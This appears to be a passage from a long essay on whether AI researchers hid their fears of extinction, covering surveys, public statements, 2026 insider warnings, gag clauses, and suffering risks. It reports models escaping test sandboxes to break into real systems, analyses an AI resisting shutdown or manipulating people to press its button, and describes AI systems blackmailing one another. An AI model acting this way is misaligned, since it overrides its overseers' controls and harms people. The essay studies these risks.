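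In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that finally used the word "extinction": "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Krueger says he initiated it. The signatories included Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, as well as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign.

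### What researchers told surveys

If researchers had hidden their worry, anonymous surveys should have revealed it. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts how human-level AI would turn out. The experts put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" result for humanity at about one in three, though "bad" includes many outcomes less severe than extinction.

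Etzioni answered later in 2016 with his own survey, under a headline saying that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Russell pointed out in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would threaten humanity. About two-thirds of respondents, including Russell, chose "more than 25 years", which Etzioni treated as beyond the foreseeable horizon. By contrast, more than half of the most-cited AI researchers who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey gave at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Etzioni also apologised for quoting, in his article, an anonymous senior member of the AAAI who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump.

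Katja Grace has led the longest series of surveys, at AI Impacts. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which she wrote in 2025, gives most of the details. The first survey was in 2016, and the second, in 2022, had 738 respondents who had published at two leading conferences. For the third, in 2023, the group wrote to about 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part, a somewhat lower response rate than in 2016. Grace ran another survey in 2024 but had not released the results when she wrote the FAQ.

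In 2023, half of the respondents to one version of the question put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5% or more. The mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), so a minority must have given much higher figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% gave at least a 10% chance on a separate question about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, such as extinction. Across the questions, the share giving at least 10% ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

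Critics thought the survey's questions suggested the idea of extinction to respondents. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, was invited to take part in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took a doomer's perspective. Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. More people would have dropped out if the extinction questions had put them off. This answers the charge of a skewed sample fairly well, but not Dietterich's point about framing, because the questions can still influence people who finish the survey.

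University College London researchers avoided giving that hint in a summer 2024 survey by asking 4,260 AI experts an open question about what worried them most. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential threat was not the main answer. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, and 9% thought the reverse. According to Grace, only 4% of those invited responded, which makes this sample harder to trust than hers. The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about something much more likely.

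In the newest survey, from November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems (Sandle 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This result can't extend the series of risk estimates because it is about policy views. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) can't extend the series either. In that study, a panel of 272 experts gave 18 out of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, with catastrophe defined as a million deaths or losses above 100 billion dollars.

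### Hidden worry, or no opinion?

In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers' median estimate of the chance of extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, when a conference audience laughed along with Etzioni, and still 5% in 2023, when Hinton and Bengio signed the statement. What researchers said publicly changed greatly over the same period. If their private estimates did not, this suggests that they were already worried in 2016 and later became more willing to say so.

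However, Grace also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, including people who couldn't remember thinking about them. Their median was also 5%. Someone who has never considered a question can't have been concealing an answer to it. For many respondents, 5% may simply be what a sensible person writes down when asked about something dreadful that they can't rule out.

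The surveys refute the public claim that experts had no concern, which Grace says is a large part of their purpose. They do not show that many researchers were frightened and waiting for someone else to speak, like the students in the smoke-filled room. Some probably were, since Russell said he had met them, but Krueger's labmates, who had no opinion on the risk, seem more typical.

The risk could also have become much more urgent to researchers while their estimate stayed at 5%. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity a century from now has little reason to change projects, but would have a very good reason if such AI might arrive within ten years.

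### Too far off, and too often wrong

The best rival explanation to a taboo is that researchers left the subject alone because they thought advanced AI was too distant to study usefully. Andrew Ng, who had led AI work at Google and the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about the risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. LeCun called the intelligence explosion "so far out that we can write science fiction about it". But he also said that people should think about an AI uprising and design precautions, even if it was very unlikely and distant. Alexander concluded in 2015 that sceptics and believers hardly disagreed about what to do next, since both wanted a few bright people to start on the problem and neither wanted a ban on research. If this explanation is right, researchers considered the danger and gave it about as much attention as a remote danger deserves.

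Machine-learning researchers had decent grounds for their scepticism. Conitzer explained in 2016 that many researchers thought AI still lacked essential components that nobody had identified. Programs had beaten human champions at chess with special-purpose techniques that were no use for anything else. Burden and colleagues, who are sympathetic to people worried about the risk, call early scepticism about the intelligence explosion "perfectly reasonable", because its proponents had neither a formal framework nor observations to support it.

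The word "usefully" is the weak point. Dafoe and Russell objected that nobody ignores climate change just because its worst effects are more than 25 years away, and Bostrom had never claimed that superintelligence was near. Some of the work didn't need advanced AI either. Burden and colleagues describe an analysis by Nate Soares and colleagues of a system with a shutdown button. If the system values being shut down less than carrying on, it will resist shutdown. If it values shutdown more, it will try to get people to press the button. If its designers make it exactly indifferent between the two, it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever the gamble fails. Researchers could have done this analysis on paper in 1990. Identifying the problems with the cleaning robot likewise required little more than existing ideas about machines that learn from rewards.

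It is unclear whether such work would have helped much. The early theory treated an AI system as an agent that maximises a fixed measure of success, but Burden and colleagues doubt that every highly intelligent system must be such an agent. Researchers who ignored the theory in 2010 may therefore have missed less than its proponents thought.

A second explanation is that failed predictions had made the field cautious. Early AI researchers promised too much, and when their methods failed on real problems, funding fell and the field's reputation suffered, in periods known as "AI winters". "Hype killed AI four times in the last five decades", LeCun wrote in 2013. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, recalls a young woman asking him at a 2017 meeting at Asilomar when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen. He writes that academics like him were averse to that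 sort of speculation and preferred to produce rigorous results now rather than predict the future.

The AI winters, often offered as an alternative explanation to a taboo, help explain both reasonable skepticism and reluctance to discuss risk. Researchers who discount a new forecast because earlier ones failed are reasoning well. But the winters also gave researchers a reason to protect the field's reputation whether or not a given forecast was sound. In 2016, Conitzer described a mindset that anything resembling unsubstantiated hype "is to be avoided at all costs", which is close to a definition of a taboo. Yampolskiy lists "Keep it Quiet" among the objections he has met, meaning that talk of danger might lead to lost funding or regulation for AI. Senior researchers contacted him and a co-author with that concern after they wrote about how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI.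 Yampolskiy is a partisan who calls some of his opponents deniers, but he is describing his own experience here.

Deep-learning researchers had more reason than most to know that a field's consensus can be wrong, because most of their colleagues had dismissed their approach for years. When Krueger first heard of neural networks in 2009, a professor told his class that they didn't work. Yet LeCun, Bengio and Hinton all played down the danger once deep learning succeeded. Krueger suspects they didn't want to spoil a victory they had waited so long for.

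### Talk or technology?

The third explanation is that researchers changed their minds because AI became more capable. Krueger, who spent a decade trying to persuade them by argument, says the next big change after 2016 was technological, not cultural. Large language models showed researchers that problems he and others had been describing for years were real. These models could do many tasks, while earlier systems had usually done only the one they were trained for, so it became harder to argue that general intelligence required some undiscovered ingredient. According to Field, the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 strongly affected how close to human level researchers thought AI had come. Conitzer writes that by 2026 AI could already do so much that worrying about it no longer required much speculation.

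Bengio's changes of mind help separate the effects of discussion and technology. Around 2014 he thought the concerns were science fiction. Within a couple of years, according to Krueger, he had come to think them valid but not pressing, and good for a few people to work on. That change came years before ChatGPT and after a great deal of argument, some of it with Krueger. He came to see the concerns as urgent only after ChatGPT, and in 2023 he put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and signed the statement. If Bengio is typical, discussion led researchers to accept the subject as legitimate, but they came to see it as urgent because of advances in technology.

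Even the first change can't be clearly attributed to the book, because deep learning was advancing quickly in those years. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best human Go players, in March 2016, just when Krueger noticed people becoming politer. Nobody can observe the book's effect without that progress, and every available account is from someone who lived through both. People did raise the danger well before the evidence that convinced most researchers, and some of the vocabulary those researchers later used already existed. But there is no way to tell from the record how many of them would have noticed the danger in 2023 if nobody had raised it before.

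### What anyone did about it

The discussion led to some action. In 2015, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. One grant funded Conitzer and a philosopher to study how machines such as self-driving cars could make ethical decisions. The money thus drew in a mainstream researcher who was hardly convinced by the warnings about extinction, though the problem he studied was not closely related to it. Burden and colleagues think the publicity around *Superintelligence* may have contributed to the rapid growth in research and funding that followed.

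There is much less sign of restraint. DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of selling their company to Google in 2014, but they had been worried before Bostrom's book appeared. The 2023 statement committed its signatories to nothing, and several of them went on running companies that were racing to build the systems it warned about. (Some had founded those companies because they were worried about AI.)

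Something like a taboo probably delayed some researchers' attention to extinction risk by a few years. The scorn was worst between about 2013 and 2016. Without it, a few people like Davison might have spoken sooner, and a paper like *Concrete Problems* might have appeared in 2013. Most of the field would still have been working on computer vision, since most researchers kept working on it after the scorn faded.

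## Do AI researchers now say in public what they believe in private?

Researchers who signed the 2023 statement agreed in public that AI might cause human extinction, but they didn't have to say how likely they thought it was or what anyone should do about it. Ten months later, a report for the US government described serious worries among workers at some leading AI companies about the safety of their own work. One of its authors said "The level of concern...is difficult to overstate" (Perrigo, 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*). Presumably these workers had told the report's authors things they weren't telling journalists.

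Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. He thinks people who hold back in this way do harm. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) urged everyone who fears that AI will kill us all to say so plainly and often, especially if they work in policy.

His main reason is that listeners pick up on how a speaker seems to feel. They tend to treat the belief that AI will kill everyone as shameful if the speaker acts ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker acts as if the threat is serious and obvious. The students in the smoke-filled room similarly took cues from one another's faces.

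Soares wants people to say frankly what they believe, and he says they can do so politely. Someone is being cowardly, in his sense, if they believe that superintelligence is likely to kill everyone but tell a senator only that terrorists might use AI to make biological weapons. He suspects that many people expect a statement far from the consensus to go over badly only because they would feel uncomfortable making it.

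He describes a dinner in late 2024 with an elected official, at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting in as little as three years.

### Who praised the book

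Soares's other evidence came from asking people to endorse *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Of the seven national security professionals they approached, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most of the well-known people they reached through a distant personal connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, also responded warmly.

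He acknowledges that this evidence is filtered. Few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied, and most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none would do so in public. We can learn little about AI researchers from the endorsements, since most researchers gave none. The private praise suggests that some politicians are more sympathetic than they say in public, though praising an author in private carries little risk, and a politician may tell the next visitor something quite different.

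A commenter called Buck, who has also given talks about AI risk, agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed but objected to treating contested claims as obvious. Listeners who don't find a claim obvious will wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots or doesn't realise how many people disagree. They may also feel unable to ask why anyone would believe it. Buck prefers to state the worry plainly while indicating which parts a newcomer might reasonably doubt. Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to pretend to be certain, but wanted people who disagree about whether the risk is 25% or 90% to start with what they agree on, which is that companies are recklessly building something they don't understand.

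Another commenter, who leans towards the 25% end, couldn't honestly say even that the race "is ridiculous and should stop", because a movement to stop it might make things worse. The commenter compared such a movement to the leftists in Iran who confidently demanded an end to the Shah's regime and then got a different revolution from the one they wanted. Someone with this view has to hedge to be candid, but listeners can't easily tell this kind of hedging from cowardice.

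### The bill that both sides cite

Soares also argues that mild proposals look suspicious when they come from people with extreme fears. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that he says would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. While his friends were drafting it, he advised them to say explicitly that AI threatens human extinction and to write rules strong enough to deal with that, but they didn't. The legislature weakened the bill further and passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

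One of the drafters concluded that Soares had been wrong, and that the bill was slightly too controversial and a milder one might have become law. Soares concluded that the bill had failed to get its message across. Senator Ted Cruz complained that regulation would put America behind China, and J. D. Vance said it would entrench the existing technology companies. Both spoke of AI as an ordinary young industry. Soares asks why the bill's supporters were requesting annual reports if they really thought everyone might die.

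A veto was likely under either theory, so it is weak evidence for choosing between them, as Soares concedes. In the discussion below his essay, he recalled telling the drafters that a franker bill would be less likely to pass but would do more for public debate, though he warned that this might be hindsight. If he remembers correctly, he and his friend partly disagreed about the bill's purpose. Buck thought a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and couldn't see which opponents it would have won over.

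When the endorsements came in, the drafter admitted that they didn't quite fit his or her view of what people could say in Washington, but pointed out that candour working in 2025 doesn't show it would have worked in 2023. Buck thought politicians had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares replied that congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023, and gave much of the credit to people who had bluntly presented arguments and demonstrations to politicians. Better AI could still be the cause, since ChatGPT had been available for more than six months by then.

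### September 2026

A year after the book came out, some of the people who had been most reluctant to comment began to speak publicly. On 8 September 2026, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was wondering for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). A few hours later, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for about three years at Anthropic and OpenAI on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, and he said that neither company was acting responsibly.

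Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but he had heard the same people express fear. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his post and the replies from other insiders. Within an hour and a half, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), confirmed that he and his colleagues believed this. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

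Anna Wang, who worked at Google DeepMind before joining Anthropic, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers think they are building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know how likely literal extinction was, but thought humanity would need a lot of luck to avoid all the bad outcomes at the current pace. Samuel Marks of Anthropic said that more senior employees were generally more concerned (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards, wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk.

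The government was less sympathetic. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", and the argument spread through Washington just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Named people have therefore confirmed first-hand that the fear exists. Coxon's claim that their senior colleagues tone it down for the press has weaker support, because he didn't name anyone or give examples. His claim resembles Russell's 2015 remark about senior people who worried privately. Marks's observation makes the claim somewhat more believable, since the people who speak to the press most are usually senior.

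If Wang is right about her peers, they knew that their colleagues were afraid because they talked about it at work, so this wasn't pluralistic ignorance. The measured tone of company interviews misled only the outsiders who took it at face value. The public might have learned a great deal from an anonymous poll of the staff, even if very little of it would have been new to the staff themselves.

The replies don't measure how many people in AI share the fear. People who agreed with Coxon had the most reason to reply, and several of them work on safety, which attracts worried people. Field found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe, so many of those who stayed quiet that week may not privately share the fear.

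People had just received new evidence, so Granovetter's model, with one resignation prompting a reply that made it safer for the next person to speak, may not fully explain the episode. In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that Coxon said such incidents helped persuade him to speak out. Clark had voiced his doubts before Coxon posted anything, so at least one senior person didn't need Coxon's example.

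Security specialists told Hall that the same incidents showed a more familiar problem. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits called them mostly security failures and thought that better security practices might be the more attainable place to start. Anthropic at first put most of the blame on operations when it disclosed in July that its Claude models had broken into real systems during three tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. In September, after finding a fourth case, it said that the models' biased reasoning and recklessness had also played a part. Someone who calls these events security incidents may be playing down a danger or may just disagree about what kind of danger it is.

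### Is extinction talk a sales pitch?

Some critics think AI researchers never kept very quiet about catastrophe. Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn that their products could wipe out humanity are really saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. He thinks the warnings also distract people from the damage AI is already doing.

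Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and prominent critic of the industry, made a related charge in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She argues that the leaders of AI companies promote their systems as superintelligent instead of discussing how faulty and unreliable they are, and lobby to police themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. Vance, who shares little of her politics, also suspected that regulation would benefit the companies themselves.

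In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else. Journalists treated Coxon and Hubinger as authorities because they build the technology, and hardly asked where their ideas came from. Ball points out that Bostrom had published the ideas in 2014, and that Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. A BBC presenter said only "Wow. Oh my god" when Hinton told the broadcaster that Hubinger's figure was not unreasonable.

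These critics disagree about sincerity. Seymour describes a sales pitch, but Ball thinks technology leaders now seem to believe their own myth. Coxon's circumstances are evidence against a sales pitch in his case. According to Constantin, he left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, and said he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. Drake Thomas, who still works there, wrote that he would give up all his shares for a 1% better chance of surviving. Zeteo's writers pointed out that this is easier to write than to do.

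If Coxon is also right that executives soften their fears for the press, that counts against the sales theory, because you would expect a salesman to exaggerate. But a measured warning might sell better than a blunt one. Investors may like to hear that a product is powerful enough to need careful handling, and be less keen to hear that it has a one in ten chance of killing them.

Ball's complaint still applies even if everyone is sincere. People who have spent years among colleagues with the same fear may be overconfident for ordinary social reasons, and building a system doesn't make someone an expert on the future of civilisation. These are good reasons to examine their arguments, but they don't show that the arguments are wrong.

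The evidence on whether talk of extinction distracts researchers from other harms is mildly reassuring. Despite years of headlines about extinction, existential threat was not the main worry that experts named to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation. Such talk could still distract the public and politicians. Soares, by contrast, thinks that talk of AI-assisted biological weapons uses up attention that politicians might otherwise give to superintelligence.

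### What AI workers keep to themselves

In October 2026, Movchan Agency published a survey of AI workers on its company blog. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of respondents had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half (54%) said this had happened more than once.

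The survey question was much broader than the headline figure about safety, and it didn't mention extinction. The 82% would include an engineer who once failed to mention that a chatbot's advertised accuracy was too high, or someone who kept quiet about a single minor fault years ago. Nearly a quarter of the workers thought their companies overstated what their AI could do, and many of the silences may have been about that. The survey's value also depends on how Movchan found respondents, since people with complaints would be more likely to answer an invitation to complain about their employer.

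Asked why they had stayed silent, 42% mentioned fear that the industry would blacklist them and 40% mentioned fear of losing shares in the company. The fear of being blacklisted is close to a taboo because it concerns a person's standing among possible employers. Fear of losing shares is about money, and a worker could have it even in a company where everyone admired people who spoke up.

Being known as a worrier may also still lower people's standing. In a 2026 interview that Qureshi summarised, an observer who studies AI researchers somewhat like an anthropologist said that "doomer" had become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. It suggests a pessimist who is sceptical of technology and doesn't get things done. A researcher at Anthropic may be able to tell colleagues about their fears without losing standing, and still not want a future investor to hear about them.

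People can also voice a concern but understate it, and asking whether they stay silent won't reveal this. Levin (2026), in *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns*, studied employees of a global consulting firm who filled in a short survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI interviewer. In 20% to 41% of the 44 sessions, depending on what counted as a favourable rating, the employee rated something favourably and then voiced a substantial concern about it. Employees often softened these concerns or avoided blaming anyone. The concerns weren't about catastrophe, but the behaviour is much like what Coxon described. It is a reason to doubt that an AI executive who makes a mild public statement is only mildly worried.

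### Silence by contract

Some AI researchers have signed contracts that limit what they can say in public. At Google DeepMind, many contracts include a non-disparagement clause, which forbids employees to criticise the company, even after they leave. Unlike a confidentiality clause, which protects secrets, it can stop someone from criticising the company even on the basis of public facts. Staff began petitioning their bosses to remove the non-disparagement clause, and the *Washington Post* reported the dispute on 3 November 2026.

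Google told the newspaper that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Google had stopped putting the clause in new contracts but hadn't changed the old ones. One employee said that if Google couldn't enforce the clause, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

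Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reports that dozens of employees joined a discussion group about the clause and that some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. The clause is a formal ban rather than a taboo, and employees could attack it in front of colleagues. It also restricts criticism of one company rather than discussion of a whole subject. An employee could perhaps say that AI in general might cause extinction without breaking the rule, but would find it hard to explain why their own project is dangerous without criticising the people who run it.

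Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, faced both contractual and informal pressure over her objection to Google's cloud-computing contract with Israel, an issue unrelated to extinction. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that a senior manager refused her request to discuss the contract in a team meeting, and that the company deleted articles she shared internally if they contained the word "genocide". Liguori had been prepared for Google to fire her, but said the risk of "being sued by Google is different". She resigned in October 2026 and spoke out anyway. In early November, a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised it.

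That promise should help show what was keeping people quiet. If many former employees now describe dangers they saw at DeepMind, the contract was probably an important obstacle. If few do, the others may fear the reaction of future employers, distrust the promise, or have little to reveal. Current employees remain in a harder position because the promise doesn't cover them.

### Taboos among the worried

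People who worry openly about extinction can have taboos of their own. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that people in AI safety had long dismissed the idea of deliberately slowing AI down, usually without much thought. She wrote that they would spend fifteen years trying to design a godlike, perfectly good AI, but considered it delusional to try to coordinate enough people to stop someone from building a dangerous one. She agreed with another writer that there seemed to have been a "quasi-taboo" on the topic.

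They did have arguments, and Grace lists several that Scott Alexander had collected. Slowing down would mostly hold back the United States and the most careful companies, leaving reckless ones to build the technology first. Worldwide coordination looked hopeless. Campaigning against AI companies would antagonise researchers there who were friends of the safety community and whose goodwill it needed. This last argument is partly about strategy and partly about not upsetting friends, so it could easily support a taboo even among people who thought they were only being strategic.

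Grace suspected other motives as well. She thought some people hoped AI would arrive in time to save them from dying of old age. Others disliked being on the same side as opponents of technology, or quickly dropped the subject because "slow down" made them think of sabotage and terrorism. She had more ordinary measures in mind, such as persuading funders to support other work or getting laboratories to agree on when to pause.

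She also disputed the assumption that restraint would be unprecedented. Societies have held back human cloning and some genetic research. From the 1970s to the 2000s, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Caution can therefore delay a valuable technology for decades, even when it shouldn't.

Grace said that she knew only her own corner of a large community, and that people had discussed some ways of slowing AI under other names. She wasn't sure that slowing AI was a good idea, only that it deserved serious thought before anyone rejected it. She had the impression that people moved towards her view when she argued with them. But she published the essay a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so here too the effect of talk is hard to separate from the effect of technology. By November 2026,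 most of the AI researchers in the survey that Sandle reported wanted to slow or stop the most advanced work.

As a pause became a respectable proposal, its drawbacks may have become harder to mention. In a later LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper on when to launch advanced AI, one commenter said the paper broke a major taboo in the community by pointing out that a pause would delay medical advances that could save people now alive, including the forum's own readers and their parents. The commenter expected the argument to be poorly received.

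Some readers took offence at the arithmetic. One said that accepting a 96% chance of the world ending was not a serious argument on behalf of people alive today. The commenter replied that this figure came only from Bostrom's simplest model, and that later versions, which included more considerations, could favour waiting longer. The reader then objected more specifically that Bostrom had barely considered how likely medicine was to extend lives without superintelligence, although he admitted that this would greatly change the best date. Others argued about whether a government that delays a cure harms patients or merely fails to help them. The commenter conceded that the case for going faster depends largely on the risk being low.

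Participants in this thread discussed the supposedly taboo point at length, and mostly on its merits. The subject may still be taboo elsewhere, because someone whose job at a safety organisation depends on supporting a pause has more to lose by bringing up its downsides than someone arguing on a forum.

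## What is missed when outcomes worse than death are not discussed?

Drescher also argues that AI safety researchers, who often discuss extinction, may be missing dangers because they avoid discussing fates worse than death. This is easier to check than the claim about machine learning, because a few people have discussed such fates publicly and at length, and we can look at what they found.

### From essays to an institute

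*Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), by Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of suffering, considers what would happen if humanity survived and spread into space. Life on a planet uses a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilisation that captured more could run vastly more minds on computers, and total suffering would grow unless hardly any of those minds suffered. In a later version of the essay, Tomasik estimated a chance of about 70% that colonising space would cause more suffering than it prevented. He counted only suffering, so someone who also counts happiness could accept the estimate and still welcome colonisation.

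Tomasik thought opponents of space colonization would almost certainly lose. Instead of trying to stop it, he proposed that they let others spread into space in return for safeguards against suffering. He also wanted to make sure that people with his concerns didn't become "a despised group".

In July 2013 he ran a Facebook poll to name a new organisation, which became the Foundational Research Institute and, in 2020, the Center on Long-Term Risk. Its *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) compares preventing extinction to buying more tickets in a lottery over possible futures. A few tickets win a utopia, but others win suffering on an unprecedented scale. The paper argues that people who care a great deal about suffering should try to reduce the number of terrible tickets.

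Max Daniel presented the institute's case at a conference in Boston. His talk, *S-risks* (Daniel, 2017), began with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a man wants Greta, a human mind uploaded to a small device, to run her owner's smart home. When she refuses, he speeds up time for her, so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. He does this to make her obey and has no wish for her to suffer.

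Daniel then argued that anyone worried about extinction from AI already accepts everything an s-risk requires. They expect superintelligent AI, which could colonise space. Most views in the philosophy of mind allow that a computer could in principle have experiences, including painful ones. People who discuss AI risk had already considered this, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls harm to such minds "mindcrime". Suffering can also be a by-product of something else or a weapon in a conflict, so an s-risk does not require a sadist. Daniel concluded that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction from AI, and that anyone who worries about extinction alone has to explain why.

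A cautious reader might rightly accept the premises more readily than the conclusion, because two disasters that depend on the same technology needn't be about equally likely. An s-risk also requires that digital minds can suffer, that something creates them in enormous numbers, and that whoever is in charge doesn't care enough to stop the suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that there are many routes to astronomical suffering and only one has to happen. If there were ten independent routes with a 1% chance each, the chance of at least one happening would be 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). But the routes aren't independent, since most of them fail if digital minds can't suffer, and sceptics would dispute the 1%.

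### Threats

An AI company that thinks only about extinction will be relieved to learn that its system cares about people, and may miss that somebody can blackmail such a system by threatening to hurt people.

If system A cares about suffering and controls resources that system B wants, B could threaten to create millions of minds in agony unless A hands the resources over. Giving in invites more threats, but if A refuses, B may carry out the threat so that its next victim believes it. B doesn't value suffering itself, and the threat would be useless against a paperclip maximiser because it doesn't care about suffering. So alignment research that succeeds with one system and fails with another can create a danger that wouldn't exist if it had failed with both.

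Very intelligent systems may find a settlement, since carrying out a threat is a waste for both sides. But each may prefer a different settlement and be unable to check what the other would really do. In *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, Drescher compares the problem to a sale between strangers who don't trust each other. They can trade if a third party holds the payment in escrow, but somebody has to set that up beforehand.

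A surrogate goal is one precaution against such threats. Designers teach a system to dread something harmless as much as it dreads the real harm, so that anyone who wants to threaten it can threaten the harmless thing instead. Say (the figures are invented) that A gives in to 90% of threats and hands over 10 units of resources each time. It refuses the other 10%, and B then creates suffering that A counts as a loss of 1,000, at a cost to B of 1. For each threat, on average:

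A loses 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109

B gains 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1 = 8.9

Now suppose that A dreads a certain pattern of tiles on the Moon as much as torture, and that laying the tiles would also reduce B's payoff by 1. If B threatens to lay them, A gives in exactly as often as before. B still gains 8.9 on average, but A's real loss falls to 9, because nobody suffers when B lays tiles. The idea is attractive because B has no reason to object. It works only if A takes the tiles as seriously as the torture; otherwise, B will go back to threatening torture.

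It is hard to make a system keep such a goal. In Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) considered a system that regards a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it as the worst possible outcome. The system might realise that nobody would make such a piece of paper except to act against its goal. The easiest way to protect itself would be to drop the goal, so it would leave the goal out of any successor it built. Yudkowsky suggested using an event that would sometimes happen anyway, which gives the system a reason to keep trying to avoid it.

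The Center on Long-Term Risk now works on a broader class of such changes, which it calls safe Pareto improvements. These change how systems bargain so that all parties are better off, whatever their original strategies were. The Center fears that early AI systems may commit to ways of bargaining that rule these changes out, and it has begun testing whether current models are willing to make such commitments.

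### Almost the right values

Most mistaken goals would lead a powerful AI to fill the universe with things that mean nothing to us, such as paperclips. A near miss, in which the system has almost the right values, can be much worse. To pursue human values precisely, a system needs a detailed description of them, which also identifies what humans would hate most. If an error reverses the sign of the system's measure of how good a future is, the system will seek out the worst future it can find.

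OpenAI had a small accident of this kind and described it in OpenAI's *Fine‑tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). Its researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages of text in a positive tone. People compared four continuations at a time and picked the best, and the model learned to produce text that they would prefer. Training was supposed to maximise

r − βd

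where r is a reward based on the human choices, d is how far the model has moved from its original way of writing, and β sets how much that distance matters. The second term is a penalty that keeps the text looking like natural language.

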